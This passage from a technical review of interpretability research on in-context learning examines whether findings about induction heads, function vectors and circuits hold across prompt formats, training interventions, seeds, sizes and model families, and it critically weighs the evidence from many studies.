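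The same tendency hurts HAPAX on ordinary prompts, where the right answer is often one it has learned to avoid. The fairest comparison is on tasks whose answers rarely repeat, where both kinds of prompt give almost the same result. HAPAX did better on word forms and meanings, and slightly better on translation, although both models translated poorly. On capitals, it scored 42.3% with ordinary prompts, against 29.6% for the normal model. It did worse at capitalising whole words, with 59.0% against 78.2%. Overall, there is no sign on these tasks that weaker copying held back abstractive ICL.

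When the answer was kept out of the examples, the two models also began to improve on abstractive tasks at about the same time. HAPAX still developed FV heads, and they mattered for its accuracy. Removing two previous-token heads from the normal model reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, while HAPAX was less sensitive to losing such heads. A model can therefore learn the same tasks while depending less on previous-token heads, although ablating only the normal model would have suggested that abstractive ICL requires them.

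#### Token loss where copying cannot help

HAPAX's token-loss difference worsened on ordinary text, but it improved at least as much as the normal model's on texts where copying could predict neither of the two tokens. On these texts, HAPAX also had a lower loss than the normal model at both positions. This selection of texts favours HAPAX, however, because it trained on this kind of token and because a model that avoids copying can rule out some wrong answers. The result still shows that a model can learn to use context without copying. Across all tokens, HAPAX predicted text much worse than the normal model. After 5,000 steps, its validation loss was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the normal model and 2.70 for the model with random omissions.

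#### Larger models, stricter masking and other seeds

The 2.8-billion-parameter run gave similar results. HAPAX scored 25.2% on ordinary prompts and the normal model scored 23.0%. When the answer was kept out of the prompt, the scores were 30.3% and 18.4%. The second gap is again partly due to HAPAX avoiding repeated labels.

A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored tokens merely similar to a copyable one, was less successful. It excluded 52.5% of the training tokens and lowered random-sequence copying by 89%. Its accuracy on abstractive tasks was 10.9% on ordinary prompts and 12.8% with the answer kept out, although it named capitals about as well as the normal model. Either the stronger suppression of copying harmed abstractive ICL, or the model lost too much other useful training. A control with 52.5% of tokens left out at random could help distinguish these explanations, but the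 only random control left out the same share of tokens as the milder version.

The main comparison used one seed per training method. Two more seeds showed the same pattern, though on different hardware and at a different numerical precision. Training was short, at 19,900 steps, or about 14% of a full Pythia run. In Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models, FV scores had just begun to rise by then, so HAPAX provides little evidence about abilities that develop later.

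### Adding copying exercises

Sabry and Belz tried the opposite intervention, Bi-Induct, which added copying exercises to the training data. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of inserting an exercise before a natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed the two directions. For each model size, every version had the same number of training updates.

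The exercises strengthened induction mainly in the smaller models. Induction heads appeared about three layers earlier in the network at 0.13 billion parameters, and about two layers earlier at 0.5 billion, than in models trained only on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and stronger induction heads. Exercises in reverse order didn't produce strong backward-copying heads at any size, so training on a task doesn't guarantee that a model will develop the matching kind of head.

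The exercises made little difference to few-shot performance on 14 standard benchmarks. The best Bi-Induct version and the naturally trained model scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other at every size. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues, the naturally trained model scored higher only at 1 billion parameters.

Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads from each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the relative change in the score on those 19 tasks:

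| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Forward copying, induction heads removed | Forward copying, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the naturally trained model more than the forward, reverse or mixed versions. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises create several redundant copying heads, whereas natural training concentrates copying in a few heads that the model needs. The evidence is uneven. In the 0.5-billion-parameter models, removing induction heads did 10.4 points more damage than removing random heads after natural training, but 14.1 points more after training with forward copying, so by this measure the naturally trained model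 depended on them less. In the smallest model, removing random heads raised the score by 17%, which suggests that the measurements are noisy.

The exercises also replaced some natural text. All the Bi-Induct models were worse at predicting natural text, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Some of the weaker few-shot performance at 1 billion parameters may therefore come from training on less of it.

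### How much induction does a model need?

HAPAX weakened induction without clearly reducing abstractive ICL, and Bi-Induct strengthened induction in two small models without clearly improving abstractive ICL. The strength of a model's induction heads therefore poorly predicts how well it will learn tasks from examples. Bi-Induct's largest models support this conclusion less strongly, because the one with the strongest induction heads also did best on the tasks from Todd and colleagues.

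Neither experiment shows that a model could learn these tasks without induction. HAPAX kept about a third of the normal model's copying accuracy and still formed one strong prefix-matching head. In Singh and colleagues' much simpler task, one induction head was enough to learn the whole task. A small amount of induction might also be enough in a language model, with the rest improving only its copying.

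Removing all prefix matching may be difficult. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining pieces of words, so a model may develop them, along with some weak prefix matching, even when training does not reward copying.

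For the same reason, HAPAX only partly tests Yin and Steinhardt's idea that FV heads develop from induction heads. FV heads formed without the usual sudden formation of strong induction heads, so they don't need it. They might still start out as weak induction heads, which researchers could check by following individual FV heads through HAPAX training.

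## Do the findings hold across prompts, formats and tasks?

Suppose ten heads matter when a model completes the capitals prompt. The same model might use other heads when the question is written as an ordinary sentence or as multiple choice with four options, or when the task is to give an antonym. If so, the model has no fixed set of "ICL heads", and it is unclear what researchers should look for in other models.

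Generalisation from one kind of prompt to another could mean that the same heads matter in both, or that a vector extracted from one works in the other. Many experiments test only one of these.

### Other wordings

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from GPT-J using prompts in one format, then added them to prompts in 20 others, which had different introductory text and different separators between questions and answers. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks:

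| Prompts | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original format, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| 20 other formats, shuffled examples | 32.3% | 76.2% |
| Original format, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| 20 other formats, no examples | 6.2% | 40.0% |

The vectors still worked in the new formats, but less well and less evenly. Without examples, the standard deviation was 16.7 percentage points.

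They also tested the antonym vector in five ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. In the other four sentences, the figure rose from at most 2.7% to between 46.0% and 61.1%. The scoring was more lenient here, because the antonym could appear anywhere in the next five tokens and the vector was active for all of them. A function vector can also override the task that a sentence sets, since one of the sentences asks for a synonym and GPT-J still gave the antonym 52.7% of the time with the vector.

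*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) later tested function vectors on the chat version of Llama 2 7B and found clearer limits. The vectors lost accuracy in ordinary sentences but still did considerably better than no vector. They worked poorly on broader tasks, such as making a toxic sentence polite, and had the opposite of the intended effect when the task was to continue a negative text positively. They did best on tasks where the 20 strongest heads had large indirect effects. Brumley and colleagues suggest that a few heads don't control broad behaviours.

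I expect the usual indirect effect to be small on such tasks anyway, because it measures the probability of the answer's first token, and a polite rewrite can begin in many ways. The choice of layer also mattered, and adding the vector at two middle layers improved performance on the broader tasks by up to 21%.

### Steering works where the model is already competent

The largest test of different wordings, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), covers 12 tasks with eight templates each, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Nadaf computes each "function vector" as the average residual stream on prompts with five examples minus the average on prompts with none, rather than by summing head outputs. This makes the vectors closer to the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues. The results therefore concern information about the task and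 can't show whether the same heads supply it.

Changing the template made little difference. In the base version of Llama, the antonym vectors reached 73.8% on the template they came from and 74.4% on the other seven. For capitals, the figures were 66.5% and 63.2%. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Some templates produced much weaker vectors than others, and those vectors did badly on every template.

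These results are probably inflated. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and at least eight vector strengths. Every template also names its task, as in "The opposite of {X} is", so the vector only has to strengthen an instruction already in the prompt. Todd and colleagues' prompts without examples contain no such instruction.

The models differed most on hypernyms, where the answer is the category that something belongs to, such as "fruit" for "apple":

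| Model | No examples | Five examples | With the vector, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 4% | 9% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 8% | 37% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 21% | 92% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 14% | 88% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 9% | 12% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 7% | 12% | 43.5% |

The vector's failure in base Llama is weak evidence about how Llama represents tasks, because the model could hardly do this task even with five examples. Across the 12 tasks, accuracy with no examples and no vector correlated strongly with steering success in every model (r above 0.7). Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has.

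"Ability" here means a score on a particular test. Base Mistral named only 18% of capitals correctly with five examples, compared with 84% for base Llama and 100% for base Gemma. A model of that size has almost certainly learned more capitals than that, so the answer format or the scoring may explain some of the low scores.

### Multiple choice and other languages

Nadaf's templates all ask for a freely written answer and differ only in how they ask. Opiełka and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms, synonyms and plurals, as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

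Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The multiple-choice vectors still formed their own cluster when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the form of the answer doesn't fully explain the difference.

To look for heads that represent the relation regardless of format, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience:

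1. Run the model on 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, and record one head's output at the last token of each.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts show the same relation and 0 if they don't, ignoring format.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks. This is the head's score.

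$$\text{score}_h = \rho\big(\cos(a_h(p_i), a_h(p_j)),\; \mathbb{1}[\text{same relation}]\big)$$

Suppose a head processes an open-ended antonym prompt, a multiple-choice antonym prompt and an open-ended plural prompt. It scores well if its outputs are most similar for the two antonym prompts, and badly if they are most similar for the two open-ended prompts. The sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs is called a "concept vector". The score is calculated without intervening on the model, so a head can score highly without affecting the answer.

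The heads with the highest similarity scores were almost entirely different from the FV heads. The last column gives the overlap to expect if the two lists of 100 were unrelated:

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared among the top 20 | Shared among the top 100 | Expected by chance among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
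| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Opiełka and colleagues infer that separate mechanisms represent the relation and produce the answer. The top of the lists fits this inference, but further down, the overlap is roughly three to seven times the level expected by chance, so the two properties aren't independent.

#### What each vector does to the answer

For the steering test, they built prompts with three antonym examples followed by two English-to-French translations, then a new word. The model normally continues with the translation, and the vector is supposed to bring back the antonym. For "salty" in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, "sweet" started at 2%. The table shows which token each vector raised most, in percentage points:

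| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su", apparently the start of French "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Function vectors generally had larger effects when their source prompts matched the test prompt, but they also carried over the language or layout of those prompts. Concept vectors had more consistent but usually smaller effects. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, so the test prompt seems to determine the output language.

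Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They can strengthen a relation already in the prompt but can't introduce one. One caveat is that Opiełka and colleagues multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15, and they chose the strength using antonym prompts, which were also part of the test.

#### Patching between formats

FV heads might look tied to a format only because researchers usually patch activations between prompts of the same format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore took average head outputs from clean prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama:

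| Clean prompts | Corrupted prompts | Largest average effect on the right answer's probability | Usual FV heads among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the top five concept-vector heads appeared in any direction. The evidence for shared function-vector (FV) heads is good in the first four rows, but the effects in the last two are too small for the ranking to mean much. Choosing between lettered options may depend on steps that an output from an open-ended prompt doesn't supply.

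Three heads ranked in the top ten for each of the three formats, yet their outputs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The same heads can therefore matter in both formats while producing largely different outputs. Some useful information must still carry over, because the multiple-choice outputs helped with open-ended questions. Vector similarity may also be a poor guide to transfer. In Nadaf's results, once the task was accounted for, the similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1% more of the variation in how well they transferred.

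### Instructions instead of examples

A prompt can also state the task directly, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues adapted the FV method to such prompts in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They averaged head outputs over prompts with a good instruction, then inserted those averages into prompts that had unrelated text or another task's instruction instead.

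The 20 strongest attention heads for instructions and the 20 strongest for examples had seven heads in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and four in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. The overlap is still only partial, so a researcher who studied only worked examples would miss most of the strongest heads for instructions.

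Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors from attention heads chosen with one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and outputs recorded on the other. Vectors that combined heads chosen with instructions and outputs from examples usually worked better than the reverse. This suggests that the instruction heads also play a small part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples do less for instructions.

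Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which Davidson and colleagues take as a sign that the vectors carry different information. For some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both.

### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

A single prompt can involve more than one job. To classify film reviews from examples, a model must work out both that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" and which reviews get which label. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call the first job "task recognition" and the second "task learning". They looked for separate attention heads for each.

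Each label has a direction $w_y$ in the residual stream that raises its logit. Let $P$ project a head's output $a$ onto the space spanned by these directions, and let $y^*$ be the right label. The two scores are:

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally can have a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero.

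Yang and colleagues separately removed the top 3% of recognition heads and the top 3% of learning heads from Llama 3 8B, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell. Without the learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30% but the share of valid labels dropped by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label but more often the wrong one.

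The first result follows partly from the method, which selects heads that push the output towards the labels. Changing the prompts was a more informative test. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect. Removing the recognition heads had little effect when the labels were replaced with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1.

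They interpret both results as evidence that the two functions are independent. But a head that recognised label sets in general should matter just as much for 0 and 1. The second result suggests that the recognition heads are partly specific to certain labels. This fits poorly with their finding that recognition heads are fairly consistent across datasets and learning heads are not.

Steering results also depended on the task. Adding the recognition heads' outputs to classification prompts without examples raised accuracy to few-shot levels, while adding the learning heads' outputs helped much less. The learning heads' outputs worked better for writing a short film review with a given sentiment, a task that has no short list of labels to recognise.

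Induction heads overlapped much more with the recognition heads, and removing either group had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute to ICL mainly by identifying the possible labels. This could explain some of the damage Crosbie and Shutova found on classification tasks, but it doesn't fit their letter-string task well, where removing the top 3% of induction heads left Llama 3 choosing almost at random between the two labels. That looks more like losing the mapping than losing the labels, although losing the labels could produce the same result if the scoring rule compared only those two labels.

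### The same head in a different role

A head can affect two tasks in opposite ways. Wang tested a group of heads in Pythia 410M that suppressed the right label on a number-rule task. The group also suppressed the right label under a different family of rules and the right answer on capitals, but it supported the right answer on antonyms. One head from the group also helped with antonyms but had little effect on capitals. The name "cancellers" therefore describes these heads' effect on certain tasks and may not fit others.

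In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in the prompt fixed and changed only the question. Each prompt stated whether there were connections from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One question asked whether a path ran from A through B to C, and the other asked whether A connected directly to C. The researchers shifted one head's output slightly and measured how later components responded. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Falcon model, one later head responded more than twice as strongly when the question was about the direct connection.

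Mohapatra and Bassett edited the residual stream in an early layer of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, so that each model reported a different fact from the one it was asked about, even though the written instruction stayed the same. After the edit, the same heads responded to different facts. To test whether the connection between two heads had also changed, they predicted the later head's response from a change in the earlier one. The squared error was lower when they used the relationship measured in the current condition instead of an average over both conditions, by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. The evidence for a changed connection is much stronger in Gemma. These tasks use instructions, so the result may not apply to worked examples.

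### What "the same heads do ICL" can mean

The weakest version of the claim is that the same heads rank highly on many kinds of prompt. Some heads do, but the usual FV score makes this result more likely because it averages over tasks, and Opiełka and colleagues also average over formats. A fairer test would rank the heads separately for each task and format, then compare the rankings. Opiełka and colleagues did this for formats, but not for tasks, when they found the three shared heads.

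A stronger version of the claim is that the heads write the same information each time, or affect the answer in the same way. This matters for monitoring because a monitor trained on the outputs of those three heads with open-ended prompts might miss the same task in a multiple-choice prompt, even if the same heads matter in both. For now, anyone making a claim about ICL heads should name the tasks and prompt format behind it, and specify whether it concerns which heads matter, what they write or how they change the answer.

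Comparisons between models also need to account for how well each model does the task. If base Llama and base Gemma appeared to use different heads for hypernyms, the reason could be that one of them can hardly do the task.

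## Do the findings hold across seeds, sizes and model families?

Comparing prompts within one model keeps the heads the same. Two models have different heads, often in different numbers, so anyone who claims that both answer "Cairo" by the same mechanism has to specify what matches between them. This applies whether the models differ only in seed, differ in size, or come from different developers.

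### What could match

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains match cell for cell. They classify cells by function, connections, timing of activity and other properties. Trott adapts this approach and proposes five kinds of correspondence between models:

| Correspondence | Example of a claim about induction heads | How a second model could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A head attends to the token after an earlier match and promotes it | It has no such head |
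| Position | The head sits about halfway up the stack of layers | Its head sits near the top |
| Development | The head forms after about 2 billion training tokens | Its head forms much later |
| Relations to other components | The head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer | Its head depends on position information instead |
| Place in weight space | The head's weights lie in a certain region of the space of possible weights | Its head does the same job with weights from another region |

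Trott considers only the first strictly necessary, because two heads can do the same thing at different depths. Agreement on the other points makes it more plausible that the heads are of one kind.

"Function" can mean an attention pattern or an effect on the answer. In Saldaña Ulloa's eight small models, a strong induction pattern did not guarantee a clear effect on copying. The correlation between a model's induction score and its gain from context was positive but not significant (rank correlation 0.57, p = 0.139), though this is a weak test with so few models.

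### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested two of the five correspondences, development and position, on previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models, with nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Trott ran each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words at 16 points in its training. A head's score is its average attention from each token to the one before, so a head that put all its attention on the previous token would score 1.

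In all four sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

The heads' positions varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the heads were only loosely concentrated in the middle layers.

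The agreement in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes, but any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. The models also share a training recipe. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and the length of the training texts predicts when induction heads form, whatever the size of the model. Pythia models all use the same batch size. If previous-token heads follow a similar rule, they form around step 1,000 because of Pythia's training settings, and a model with other settings would form them at another time.

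Trott measured only attention, and for one of the simplest tasks a head can perform. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a harder task, identifying the intended sense of an ambiguous word, at all 154 checkpoints of nine 14-million-parameter Pythia seeds. According to a summary in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the layers containing the most important heads again varied between seeds.

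Most developers release a single training run per model, without other seeds or checkpoints. One objection to this programme is that nobody can therefore study how findings generalise. Trott agrees that this is a problem and adds that existing models reflect commercial and research interests, so they don't represent all the models that could exist. But Trott argues that the question still matters, that researchers can start with Pythia and OLMo 2, and that studying where attention heads are located doesn't require checkpoints. This reply is fair, but it leaves the evidence concentrated in very few model families.

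### Retraining the same model

#### Matching attention patterns

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small architectures repeatedly with different seeds. They made 50 runs of each model with two, four or eight layers and five runs of each version of GPT-2 small. To find out whether a head in one run has a counterpart in the others, they:

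1. record its attention pattern on each of 100 prompts;
2. compute the cosine similarity with every head in the same layer of a second run, averaged over the prompts;
3. keep the best match;
4. repeat this for every other run and average the best matches.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers generally had the poorest matches, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. Poorly matched heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions in deeper layers, although these correlations were small and noisy.

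Bali and colleagues retrained the models with weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large. Heads in the deeper models then matched much better between seeds, and the models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. Two developers could therefore train equally good models and reach different conclusions about how universal their heads are.

Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured similarity differently for the stream, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that different arrangements of heads can supply later layers with similar information. Their prompts had at most 50 tokens, which limits how much ICL they could involve. Also, two heads with matching attention can still write different information to the stream.

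#### Moving the answer with as few heads as possible

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seeds by intervention. They ran a model on two versions of the names task with different right answers, then copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from one run into the other. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose copied outputs made the model switch to the other prompt's answer on more than 90% of prompts.

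Ten runs of Pythia 160M, differing only in their seed, all did the task with 91 to 99% accuracy. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the last run, the smallest sufficient set found had five heads.

These counts exaggerate some of the differences because they depend on a cut-off. If the best head succeeds on 91% of prompts in one run and 89% in another, the first has a one-head circuit and the second needs at least two heads, although the models are nearly the same. But the cut-off can't explain the largest differences, since the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another. Testing on too few prompts can also make the counts wrong. In other models, a set of heads whose true success rate was half a percentage point below the cut-off still passed 38% of the time when tested on 100 prompts.

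The heads also change within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest set of heads changed twelve times between successive checkpoints.

Much circuit research relies on GPT-2 small, which needed three heads for the names task. Five models with the same architecture, trained by another group with different seeds, each needed two. The difference could come from the seed or the training recipe, but either way, a circuit found in GPT-2 small may not be typical of its architecture.

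#### Six seeds and a secret code

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained a model with 51 million parameters six times on children's stories. Some texts contained a code word and later asked for it:

> The secret code is maple. … What is the secret code?

All six models learned to answer. To find the heads responsible, the study measured how varied each head's output is across 2,000 such prompts. The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the amount of variation along each independent direction, and from them it computes an effective number of directions:

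$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Each head's score reflects how many directions its outputs spread over. A head that writes along a single direction on every prompt scores 1, and one whose outputs spread evenly over 20 directions scores 20. In one seed, the scores of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task. These heads had begun to attend to the code word, which differs from prompt to prompt. Removing the four heads cut accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while accuracy was 84.7% after removing four other first-layer heads. In the other five seeds, the method picked out heads in the last three of the eight layers.

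The study also removed heads from a second seed's model, choosing those with the same numbers as the first seed's heads. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 25.1%, about as far as when the second seed's own four heads were removed (27.3%). The study concludes that both models use the same first-layer heads and that the second also uses later ones. This is doubtful, because head numbers don't correspond across seeds. A simpler explanation is that removing almost any four first-layer heads harms the second model's accuracy. The control can't rule this out, because its random heads came from the last two layers.

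The second seed was also more accurate with longer gaps and distracting text, at 66% compared with 33% for the first. Models that score equally well on one test may score differently on another because they work differently inside, but comparing only two models can't establish that the heads caused the difference.

### Are a few induction heads necessary in every model?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* makes a stronger claim about induction, that a circuit of three to six induction heads is causally necessary in every model tested. The largest, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, because it is a mixture of experts in which each layer sends a token through eight of its 64 MLPs.

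Each test prompt has 256 tokens. A pair of random tokens, A B, appears once among random filler, and the prompt ends with A. The study selected every head that attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as an even spread of attention would, removed these heads together, and compared the result with removing random heads from the same layers. These are the numbers of right answers on 2,000 prompts in its three largest models:

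| Model | Heads removed | Before removal | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 (4.05%) | 5 (0.25%) | 88 (4.40%) |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 (1.00%) | 1 (0.05%) | 44 (2.20%) |
| OLMoE | 4 | 96 (4.80%) | 0 (0%) | 26 (1.30%) |

The intact models failed on at least 95% of the prompts but still did far better than chance, which is 0.01% with 9,900 possible tokens. So the selected heads do help these models copy, but "necessary" applies only to the few prompts the models got right, of which OLMo had 20. In OLMoE, removing random heads also eliminated almost three quarters of the right answers, so most of the drop there isn't specific to the selected heads.

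Low accuracy can also understate a model's ability to do induction. In another control, the study removed a larger set of random heads from Pythia 1B, and accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, averaging 8.02%. The study could not find a consistent reason. Apparently some heads in the intact model suppress an answer it could otherwise give, which makes 4.05% a poor baseline for deciding what the ability depends on. The log-probability of B would be more informative, because it can change on all 2,000 prompts.

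The evidence for OLMoE is better on ordinary text. At positions in web text where the next token had already occurred, removing OLMoE's four heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

The size of the circuit also varies more widely than "three to six" heads. Two heads accounted for nearly all the correct answers in Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B, while Pythia 410M kept some accuracy until all eleven of its strong induction heads were removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measured loss on repeated text instead of accuracy, and found that removing the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2-medium eliminated only 4.7% of the benefit of repetition. In GPT-Neo 125M, removing random heads from the same layers as a larger group of related heads eliminated 97.1% of that benefit, so the study doesn't count that model as evidence.

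There is also an apparent contradiction for Pythia 160M, which arises because two studies tested different things. He and colleagues tested which heads are sufficient for induction and found no sufficient set of fewer than twelve in any of the ten runs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested which heads the model can't do without. The results can both hold, because removing two heads can be enough to stop a process that also needs ten others.

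*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also reports that about 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work regardless of model size. This consistency is largely a result of the method. The study ranked the heads in each of three models, examined only the top 20.8%, and found that most of those fell into a known category, so the share could not have exceeded 20.8%. A separate calculation without this limit gave 4.7% for OLMo 1B and 27.3% for OLMoE. The study restricts its claim to models of the same family and similar scale.

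### Circuits across training and scale

The best-known evidence that circuits generalise is in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits at up to 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks, which were the names task, choosing "he" or "she", choosing a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each model and checkpoint, they kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

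Models of different sizes learned these tasks after training on similar amounts of text, and the relevant heads appeared at about the same time. Induction heads formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the right name formed between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads gained and lost these functions during training. In Pythia 160M, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed about the same.

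To check whether the method of solving the task had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how Pythia 160M does the names task at the end of training. Given "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to", it works roughly like this:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Other heads pass this on, so that later heads attend less to John.
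3. Name-copying heads attend to Mary and promote her name. Further heads lower the score of the repeated name.

For each step, they computed how much of the possible effect comes from the heads the account names:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the named heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could feed the same step}}$$

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in step 3. They stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, and were also high in the larger models. The differences were small; for example, the larger models, unlike Pythia 160M, also use heads that attend directly to the earlier copy of a repeated name. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

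This is good evidence that the same steps matter at several sizes of Pythia. It is weaker evidence about what else the larger models do, because Tigges and colleagues derived the steps from one small model and then looked for them elsewhere. They note that they studied only one model family and simple tasks, and that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. None of their tasks involves learning from worked examples.

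Later work supports their distinction between heads and steps, but gives less reason to expect the same steps in other model families. Results from He and colleagues on the same names task, across ten seeds of Pythia 160M, fit the idea that different heads can carry out the same steps, though they didn't test the steps themselves. Biderman, who co-authored the 2024 study, now argues with her colleagues that claims about one numbered component describe a model at the wrong level because such details fluctuate. They add that in many settings even the high-level mechanisms differ.

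Tigges and colleagues had already found that heads doing the same thing in two model families can have opposite effects on the answer. Heads that lower the score of repeated names hurt GPT-2 small on the names task but help Pythia. In Pythia, both names already have high scores when these heads act, so the heads lower the score of John, who appears twice. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also summarises a companion study by Xu, in which Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE depended on heads with different attention patterns for the same task.

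Changing the architecture can also change the relative importance of induction heads and FV heads. In Kapl and colleagues' looped and grown models, induction heads eventually mattered more than FV heads for predicting tokens late in a text, unlike in their ordinary model.

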